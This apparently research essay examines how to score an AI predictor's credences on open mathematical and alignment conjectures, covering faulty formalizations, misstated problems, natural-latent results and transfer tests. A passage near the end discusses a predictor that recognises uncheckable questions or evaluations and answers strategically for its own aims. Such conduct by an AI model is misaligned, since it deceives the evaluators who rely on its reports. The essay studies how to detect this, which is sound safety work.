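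Still, coding errors may do less damage than the earlier steps. Suppose the 0.9 in the example is a credence in the Lean version, 14% of such versions are unfaithful, and the intended statement is true half the time when the code is unfaithful. If the 0.9 still holds for the faithful versions, the intended statement has probability 0.86 × 0.9 + 0.14 × 0.5 = 0.84. The informal claim's probability then falls from 0.56 to 0.54.

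### Correct answers to the wrong question

A problem's wording can also fail to capture the intended question before anyone writes code. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran an AI agent on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. Of the 200 candidate solutions that mathematicians could mark as right or wrong, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those 63 answered the question Erdős meant to ask.

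Only some of the other 50 point to badly stated problems. The agent didn't have the website's definitions, so it often chose a different but legitimate meaning for a technical term. Problem 75, however, was flawed. The website had copied it accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but the version in the paper was wrong. The team learned this from outside experts only after the agent had solved the problem as written.

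For some problems, people agreed on the meaning only after a solution had appeared. Problem 728 was so vague that nobody knew whether the first AI proof, which Kevin Barreto had obtained, answered the intended question. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that participants in an online forum then identified the version they took to be the real problem, and that Barreto had GPT-5.2 Pro extend its argument to that version. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that Thomas Bloom had already been choosing the most sensible reading of ambiguous problems for his list. A credence in "Erdős Problem 728" from before the forum's decision can't be scored, because the problem had no definite truth value without an agreed meaning.

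Even an official statement may differ from the question most people have in mind. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problems is whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, can break down after a smooth start. In 2026, OpenAI proved that they can if a smooth external force acts on the fluid. The official statement allows such a force in its two versions of breakdown, but not in its two versions of lasting smoothness. The proof leaves open whether the flow always stays smooth without a force.

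According to Scientific American, most experts leave the force out when they write down the Navier-Stokes problem because they assumed it made no difference. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls the force a controversial loophole. OpenAI's formal proof used the statement already in *Formal Conjectures* with only technical changes, so the code wasn't at fault. Someone who had given breakdown a credence of 0.2 would get a Brier penalty of 0.64 on the official version, but would have no score yet on the version most experts had in mind.

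### Counterexamples that change definitions

The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976) that mathematicians often discover what they mean by a term only when a counterexample forces them to decide. His main example is Euler's formula for polyhedra, $V-E+F=2$, where $V$, $E$ and $F$ are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube satisfies the formula, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its interior does not, since 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

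One response is to insist that the hollow cube was never a real polyhedron, which Lakatos calls "monster-barring". Another is to keep the definition and restrict the formula to a safe class, such as convex polyhedra. Lakatos preferred to find the step of the proof that fails for the hollow cube and make it an explicit condition of the theorem. Changing a definition can therefore be real progress, and not just a way to avoid admitting an error.

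ARC revised its conjecture in a similar way, but its versions failed because they were too easy to prove. Each revision changed the statement and kept the hope behind it, though the hope has also changed since 2025. That year, ARC expected to treat some logical facts, such as the value of a queen in chess, as regularities without an explanation. In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher who had returned to ARC writes that it now expects to explain everything in a purely computational system. "Neural networks have explanations" is therefore a stronger claim in 2026 than it was in 2025.

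A registered credence is hard to score if the conjecture's wording can change afterward. Suppose a predictor gives 0.8 to each of 100 conjectures. Mathematicians prove 60 and refute 40, but then prove revised versions of 25 of the refuted ones after a small change to a definition. On the original wording, 60% of the conjectures are true and the predictor looks overconfident by 20 points. On the revised wording, 85% are true and it looks slightly underconfident. An evaluator who can choose the wording after seeing the results can therefore make the predictor look well or poorly calibrated.

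The registration should therefore state which wording will be scored. The safest rule is to score the exact wording that the predictor saw, but then the score partly measures how well the predictor anticipates slips, like those in the misstated conjectures from recent papers. It is better to ask for one credence in the literal statement and another in the statement after minor repairs, and to agree beforehand on which repairs count as minor.

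Lean code needs a fixed version too, because an update to Lean's library can change the meaning of an unedited statement. *Formal Conjectures* uses frozen snapshots tied to a particular version of Lean, and corrections go only into the next snapshot.

### Narrowing the gap

One remedy is to write several formal versions of the same informal claim, as *Formal Conjectures* encourages its contributors to do, and ask for a credence in each. For the no-coincidence conjecture, the versions could differ in the share of random circuits that $V$ must reject and in the permitted length of the advice. If a predictor gives 0.7 to one version and 0.1 to another, its answer depends heavily on details that the informal claim doesn't specify.

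Agreement between versions is less informative than it looks. All the versions would concern reversible circuits, so none would test whether the hope extends to networks trained on real data. They might also have to be true or false together, in which case an evaluator should count them as a single claim. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones.

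The evaluator can also ask the predictor for a separate credence that the formal statement is faithful. For the coding step, the evaluator could test this credence by mixing old versions of the 291 corrected statements with statements that passed an audit, then asking how likely each is to be faithful. The corrections are public, so some models may have seen them in training. There is no comparable test for the step from a worry to a mathematical claim, and that step probably matters more in alignment.

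Trying to prove a statement is another good way to check it. *Formal Conjectures* regularly runs AlphaProof on its collection to look for proofs and disproofs, and most of those it finds result from errors in the statements. It also includes 2,752 simple statements that test whether definitions behave as expected. But a prover can expose a mistake only in a statement it can settle. A flawed statement that is as hard as the intended one will survive, so selection by solvability affects this check too, and the wording of the conjectures that stay open longest is tested least effectively.

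Somebody has to judge whether resolving the formal statement settles the informal claim. The evaluator can name adjudicators in advance and keep the predictor's credence hidden from them. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* describes the Clay Institute's strict procedure for its prizes. A solution must appear in an approved publication, withstand at least two years of scrutiny and win broad acceptance among mathematicians. These rules can establish that a proof is correct, but they didn't prevent the dispute over whether the official problem was the right one.

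Adjudication also takes a lot of work. Feng and colleagues found that the longest and hardest part was checking whether a solution was already known and whether it addressed the intended problem. In alignment, the people who understand a conjecture best often work on the scheme that depends on it, so the panel should include others. If the panel splits, the evaluator can report the score under both verdicts, but the two scores will be far apart if the credence was near 0 or 1. No panel could yet reach a verdict on some claims. For example, whether explanations of neural networks can reveal rare catastrophic behavior will stay unclear until someone has found such explanations for a network capable of that behavior.

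## Whether calibration on familiar mathematics carries over to new alignment claims

Suppose a predictor's credences match how often claims turned out to be true across several thousand resolved claims in number theory, graph theory and algebra. The developers of the alignment scheme then ask about their conjecture on misleading arguments, and the predictor gives it 85%. To rely on that number, they need the predictor to be as well calibrated on new alignment conjectures as on the mathematics the evaluator scored. This *transfer claim* is the exchangeability assumption applied to two particular sets of claims, so one can ask how the sets differ and look for evidence on whether the differences affect calibration.

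### What changes between the two sets

A predictor can score well on familiar mathematics from memory alone. Suppose an evaluator asks about 1,000 textbook statements. The predictor recognises 900 of them and gives each 99%, and 99% of those are true. It gives 80% to each of the other 100, of which only half are true. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, which is low. It will recognise none of the new alignment claims, and if it gives each of them 80% and half are true, its ECE on them will be 0.30.

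New conjectures are also harder than textbook theorems, which all have known proofs. Difficulty matters even within one set of competition problems. GPT-5 "proved" BrokenMath's false versions of problems more than twice as often when it couldn't solve the original. A predictor can stay calibrated on harder claims by giving less extreme credences, but only if it detects that they are harder.

The base rate may also be different for alignment claims. Among the resolved conjectures in the last few collections, the share that were true ranged from under half to about three quarters. Nobody knows the share for alignment claims, and the correction for a new base rate requires it.

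Unfamiliar concepts are a further problem. The terms in a conjecture about graphs occur in thousands of papers, and a predictor may have learned which kinds of bound usually hold, but an alignment conjecture may concern an object that somebody defined last year. Alignment theory also has only a handful of attractive conjectures that failed, while graph theory has a long record of them for a predictor to learn from.

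Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that large language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in a suitable format. They also trained models to predict whether they knew an answer, but this skill carried over only partly to new tasks, where the predictions were poorly calibrated. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, also concludes from the literature that calibration is worse on new material than on familiar material. It attributes this to language models learning how people express confidence rather than how often people are right when they express it.

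Models' scores hold steady across the monthly editions of BrokenArXiv, which suggests that they don't rely heavily on memorized material. But the scores measure accuracy, which can hold steady even when a model's stated confidence is far from its actual accuracy.

### One hundred open conjectures

Khaitan and colleagues came closest to a transfer test on research mathematics when they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra forecast its own success on 100 open conjectures. They chose geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study shapes, because the team included specialists who could judge the results. On 12 August 2026, the model listed 50 little-known conjectures and 50 somewhat better-known ones, giving itself at least a 50% chance of success on each.

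Until 1 September, the same family of models worked on all 100, with web search, numerical computation, and parallel copies that did the research and reviewed it. The researchers accepted a solution only after a separate copy had checked it, and they later had every accepted solution formalized in Lean. Some of the Lean proofs assume standard geometric facts, because Lean's library doesn't yet contain the necessary theory.

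The main analysis excluded thirteen conjectures. Eight had been solved before the model gave its forecasts, two of them by the model while drawing up the list. The list marked three of the eight as solved and wrongly described the other five as open. Three more conjectures turned out not to be clear true-or-false questions.

The last two exclusions are conjectures that the model resolved only as written. One of them says that, outside a certain range of a parameter $a$, a particular equation for convex functions has only quadratic solutions. The range leaves out $a=0$, where the equation reduces to $0=0$. The model could therefore refute the statement with

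$$f(x,y)=\tfrac12(x^2+y^2)+x^4,$$

which is convex, meets the other conditions and isn't quadratic. The other conjecture concerns generalized surfaces in which a sheet may count more than once. The original requires whole-number multiplicities, but the version on the list didn't mention them. The model stacked infinitely many parallel planes with rapidly shrinking fractional weights, which refutes the version on the list and leaves the original open. Khaitan and colleagues counted both as failures, and report how the results change with the rules for counting:

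| Conjectures counted | Number | Solved | Average stated chance | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the list | 100 | 13 | 0.624 | 0.346 | 0.709 |
| Open at the time of the forecast, literal solutions accepted | 92 | 11 | 0.615 | 0.347 | 0.660 |
| The same, intended solutions only | 92 | 9 | 0.615 | 0.350 | 0.718 |
| The same, without the five badly stated entries | 87 | 9 | 0.617 | 0.351 | 0.714 |

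The model is overconfident by about the same amount in every row. Its stated chances add up to about 54 solved conjectures out of 87, but it solved nine. If those chances were correct and the outcomes independent, the probability of solving nine or fewer would be about $10^{-24}$.

The evidence that the model could rank the conjectures is much weaker. It solved four (24%) of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and five (7%) of the other 70. But five of the nine solutions come from two families of closely linked problems. Resampling whole families to account for these links gave a 95% interval for the AUROC of 0.41 to 0.91, which includes 0.5, the value expected from guessing. The model solved only one of the better-known conjectures, and it had given that one the lowest chance it was allowed to state.

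The model's high forecasts often came from mistaking a reduction for a proof. For example, it gave 85% to a conjecture about a surface called the critical hyperbolic catenoid after reducing the problem to the signs of two explicit quantities, but it couldn't establish the signs. This is a serious error in forecasting whether the model will finish a proof, but it may be a smaller one in forecasting whether the conjecture is true, because a successful reduction can be good evidence even when the last step is missing.

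A predictor that is calibrated at every level remains calibrated on a set selected by its own credences, so letting the model pick the conjectures doesn't excuse the result. The request for 100 conjectures with a chance of at least 50% is a better excuse, since it may have raised the stated chances. Of the 87 stated chances, 42 are between 0.50 and 0.59, just above the threshold. The forecast event was also loosely defined. The paper refers to one or two focused sessions and the original list to several weeks, and the researchers don't report how much effort went into each problem.

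All these numbers concern the chance of solving a problem. The model gave itself a 55% chance of resolving a conjecture about surfaces of constant mean curvature, and then refuted it. Nobody asked the model how likely the conjecture was to be true, and its answer could have been 5% or 95%. Other mathematicians have since resolved three more of the 87 problems, so a test of the model's credences in truth could use at most twelve of them.

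### Resolved conjectures from alignment theory

Alignment theory has a few resolved conjectures. The best documented come from work on *natural latents* by John Wentworth and David Lorell, who want to know when two minds, such as a person and an AI system, must share a concept. A latent is an unobserved variable that summarises what several observations have in common. For example, two blurry photographs of the same traffic light have its colour in common. Either photograph is enough to work out the colour, and someone who already knows the colour can learn nothing more about one photograph from the other.

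Let $X$ and $Y$ be the observations and $\Lambda$ the latent. Write $I(A;B\mid C)$ for the information that $A$ and $B$ share once $C$ is known. A *stochastic* natural latent satisfies

$$I(X;Y\mid\Lambda)\le\varepsilon,\qquad I(\Lambda;X\mid Y)\le\varepsilon,\qquad I(\Lambda;Y\mid X)\le\varepsilon .$$

The colour of the light together with an unrelated coin flip also meets these conditions, although no photograph reveals the coin. The definition of a *deterministic* natural latent excludes this case, because either observation alone must nearly determine the latent's value. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one also exists, with errors larger by at most a constant factor. This is easy to prove when the errors are zero, since one can leave the coin flip out of the latent. They needed the approximate version, and in April 2025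 they offered $500 for a proof.

Four months later they closed the bounty with a proof of their own, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025). In September, *Natural Latents* (2025) presented the result as proved and built on it. Meanwhile, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen were working through the proof, hoping to improve the constant. After about 20 hours they found a fatal flaw, as they recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026).

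The flaw was in a lemma about replacing a latent with a fresh sample from its distribution given one observation. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* described the lemma as an "intuitive claim which is surprisingly tricky to prove". The lemma is false, and in some cases the error grows without limit. Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, conceded the mistake and proved a version with a different measure of error, but this didn't repair the theorem.

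The conjecture turned out to be true. In January 2026 Harwood and Gillen still expected this, because in all their numerical searches the best deterministic latent had at most about 1.82 times the error of the best stochastic one. In August, Lorell used language models to produce a Lean proof with a constant of 1,771. Later proofs lowered the constant to 96 and showed that the ratio can reach at least 1.948, so the searches had missed the worst cases.

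A second bounty, from May 2025, was for a proof about *redunds*, which need to satisfy only the last two of the three conditions. The claim to be proved was that any two variables have a redund containing everything that any other redund contains, again with errors larger by at most a small constant factor. The claim is false in that form. Let $X$ be a string of $n$ random bits and let $Y$ be a copy of it, except that the whole copy is erased with a tiny probability $\varepsilon$. Each bit of $X$ is then a redund with an error of $\varepsilon$, but a redund that contains all the bits has an error of about $n\varepsilon$, and $n$ can be arbitrarily large.

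| Claim | What researchers expected | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| A stochastic natural latent implies a deterministic one | true | true, after a flawed first proof |
| Resampling preserves redundancy, with the original error measure | true, with a published proof | false |
| A redund containing all others exists, within a constant factor | true, to judge by the bounty | false |
| The error ratio never exceeds about 1.82 | suggested by searches | false, it reaches at least 1.948 |

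An older result was also negative. Two agents who make the same predictions and use natural latents must have nearly the same latents, but *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth, 2024) showed that this agreement is fragile.

Other parts of alignment theory add little evidence. ARC's early conjecture about random graphs turned out to be true, and in agent foundations, Gaifman's condition on universal claims turned out to be impossible for a computable reasoner to satisfy. The main theorem about debate was published with its proof, so nobody had a chance to forecast it.

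Setting aside the numerical ratio, researchers expected three claims about natural latents to be true, and one was. This is very weak evidence of overconfidence. The 95% confidence interval for the share of true claims runs from 1% to 91%. Nobody recorded probabilities for the claims, but if a perfectly calibrated predictor had given each one 80%, at most one would still have been true about 10% of the time, even if the claims were independent. They aren't, because they share authors and definitions, and the false lemma was a step in the first proof of the true conjecture.

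The episode is more informative about resolutions than about credences. An evaluator who compiled a test set in September 2025 would have marked the false lemma as true because a proof had been published. In a field with few readers, such an error can go unnoticed for months. Tests on alignment conjectures therefore need machine-checked proofs even more than tests on famous problems do.

### The case for optimism

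*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, gives the best theoretical reason to hope for transfer. They studied base models, which are trained only to predict text, and measured a model's confidence in an answer as the share of its sampled answers with the same meaning. This confidence was well calibrated on a range of open-ended questions, although nobody had trained the models for it.

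Their explanation resembles the argument that an optimal estimator must be calibrated. If an easily computed adjustment to a model's confidence would lower its training loss, the model tends to learn that adjustment during training. But the adjustment is easy only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed over the possible meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predicted that calibration would fail when a model reasons at length, because it can't predict in advance which answer the reasoning will reach. Their experiments confirmed this, and also showed that training a model to follow instructions breaks calibration.

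Both conditions of the argument are in doubt for open conjectures. Training rewards a model for matching its training text, which for an open conjecture contains people's opinions instead of the answer. If 88% of the passages on P versus NP favor P ≠ NP, a base model that outputs that answer 88% of the time is well calibrated as a predictor of text, whether or not P ≠ NP is true. Calibration also holds up best for quick answers, and a quick answer is a poor way to judge a hard conjecture.

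Researchers can also train for calibration directly. In 2022 Lin, Hilton and Evans taught GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems, and it remained moderately calibrated on types of problem it had not been trained on. Those problems were also arithmetic, so the result shows transfer only between closely related tasks.

A cheaper option is to rescale a model's probabilities using held-out questions with known answers, which *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* describes as imposing calibration from outside. On the geometric conjectures, a very simple rescaling would have worked. Dividing the odds of every forecast by 16 gives about the right number of successes in total, and roughly the right number in each band:

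| Stated chance | Conjectures | Expected successes as stated | Expected after dividing the odds by 16 | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 22.1 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 11.8 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 12.3 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 6.6 | 1.8 | 3 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |

Many other corrections would fit nine successes equally well. But if most of the error in a new field is a single shift in the odds, an evaluator needs to estimate only that shift, which takes far fewer resolved claims than estimating a whole reliability table.

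But the correction factor has to be fitted on outcomes from the field being forecast. The researchers got 16 by fitting it on the outcomes of the open conjectures. If they had used exercises that the model solves about as often as it predicts, the factor would have been near 1, and the forecasts for the conjectures would have stayed about as wrong as before.

### Questions that nobody can check

A predictor might also behave differently on questions whose answers nobody can check. This could happen simply because no outcome ever corrected its answers to such questions. The predictor could also be acting strategically, having learned to recognise questions without a known answer and give whatever reply served some aim of its own. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that current AI systems can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, and recognising a well-known open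 problem should be easier than detecting an evaluation.

LawZero's Predictor is meant to avoid both problems. The innocent one is serious here because in many fields the Predictor's training data contains hardly any verified facts, only records of what people wrote. Bengio and colleagues reply that whenever the data records somebody asserting a claim, the Explainer must include the claim's being true among the possible reasons they asserted it. The Predictor then has to estimate whether the claim is true, and training improves that estimate according to how well it helps explain the records. For example, if forty papers rely on a lemma and their numerical checks all succeed, the lemma's being true is a simpler explanation than forty coincidences.

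This gives the Predictor practice at the right kind of question without supplying the answers. Forty papers may also rely on a lemma because one respected author published a proof, as happened on a small scale with natural latents. The paper treats generalization to such fields as an assumption that developers must test.

Even if training converges as the paper assumes, the guarantee against confident errors limits only their share of all questions. If one question in 10,000 concerns an open conjecture, the Predictor could be overconfident about all of those questions and still have a failure rate of only 0.01%.

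The reply to the worry about strategic lying is that training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it answers, so training doesn't select for useful lies. A predictor that pursued a harmful plan would have to make many coordinated errors, and Bengio and colleagues argue that such predictors are extremely rare among those with the same training loss. This argument is reasonable for coordinated plans, but a single mistaken prediction could also cause harm, for example by leading people to trust a scheme whose central conjecture is false. LawZero acknowledges that the safety case doesn't cover one-off honest mistakes.

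Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, makes a more limited promise, that one can trust the system's high confidence even though it may withhold knowledge. (ELK, eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to report its actual knowledge.) That promise doesn't cover a credence of 85%. The July paper adds that the method might entirely miss knowledge the model can't put into words.

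An evaluator can test whether a predictor treats uncheckable questions differently by using claims that only look uncheckable. Mathematicians often hold a proof for weeks before publishing it, and meanwhile their theorem looks like an open problem to everyone else. First Proof, a 2026 collection of ten unpublished research problems whose authors knew the answers, shows that researchers are willing to supply such problems. The evaluator could mix a few hundred secretly settled claims with open ones and score the predictor on the settled ones. If the two groups look alike, the predictor cannot behave well only on the claims with answers. The settled claims may still be easier than the open ones, since somebody managed to settle them. The test therefore addresses the worry about strategic behavior much better than the worry that calibration fails on harder claims.

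Bengio and colleagues suggest simpler checks that developers could run all the time. Developers could compare the predictor's credence in "X is true" with its credence in "the author asserts X", which should differ for doubtful claims. They could also translate or paraphrase a claim to see whether the answer changes, and repeat such checks in fields where the data contains assertions but almost no verified facts.

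### Tests of transfer

The most direct test is to hold out a whole field. An evaluator tunes the predictor, including any rescaling of its probabilities, on every field but one, scores it on the field left out, and repeats this for each field. A random split of the claims would put theorems from the same field in both halves, so it wouldn't test the predictor on unfamiliar mathematics.

Suppose the evaluator does this for ten fields and finds that the predictor is overconfident by 5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 8 points between fields. If alignment theory is like one more field drawn from the same population, a 95% prediction interval for its error is

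$$5\pm 2.26\times 8\times\sqrt{1+\tfrac1{10}}\approx 5\pm19,$$

which runs from 14 points of underconfidence to 24 points of overconfidence. Adding thousands of claims within each field would remove some noise but wouldn't shrink the real differences between fields. The most relevant fields to hold out are probably information theory, complexity theory and cryptography, since alignment conjectures borrow most of their mathematics from them.

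An evaluator can separate memory from skill by splitting conjectures by the date they were resolved. If calibration is much worse on conjectures resolved just after the training cutoff than on similar ones resolved just before it, the pre-cutoff score depended on remembered answers. To help isolate the effect of unfamiliar concepts, the evaluator can also take the conjectures resolved after the cutoff and compare those that use old definitions with those whose main definition is newer than the cutoff, supplying the definition in both cases.

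An easier version is to restate a known theorem in invented vocabulary, define every term, and ask for a credence again. The two statements are equivalent, so a predictor that can detect this should give them the same credence. If it gives 0.99 to the familiar version and 0.70 to the disguised one, much of the 0.99 came from recognizing the theorem, which would not be possible for an alignment conjecture with new vocabulary.

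An evaluator can raise difficulty in steps by increasing the prover's budget and scoring each newly settled group of claims separately, as with generated conjectures. Another way is to keep the claims fixed and give the predictor less time for each, first an hour, then a minute, then a second. Many claims that it can work out in an hour will be too hard for it in a second, and the evaluator has the answers to all of them. A well-calibrated predictor should give less extreme credences when it has less time. If 79% of the claims it puts at 0.8 are true when it has an hour, but only 60% are when it has a second, it doesn't adjust its credences enough when claims are too hard for it to work out. This test imitates a hard conjecture imperfectly, because resolving one may take an idea that nobody has had yet, which a lack of time doesn't reproduce.

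Alignment conjectures are unfamiliar, new and hard at once, and a predictor that stays calibrated under each change separately may still fail when they coincide. The evaluator should therefore reserve the hardest and newest claims in a held-out field for a final test, and run it only once. Such claims are scarce. Suppose provers settle 1,200 recent conjectures, a tenth are in the chosen field, a third of those use definitions newer than the cutoff, and a third of what remains is hard enough. That leaves about 13 claims, which gives a margin of error of about 22 percentage points around a share of 80%. Reducing the margin to eight points would take roughly 100 such claims, or about 9,000 resolved conjectures at the start.
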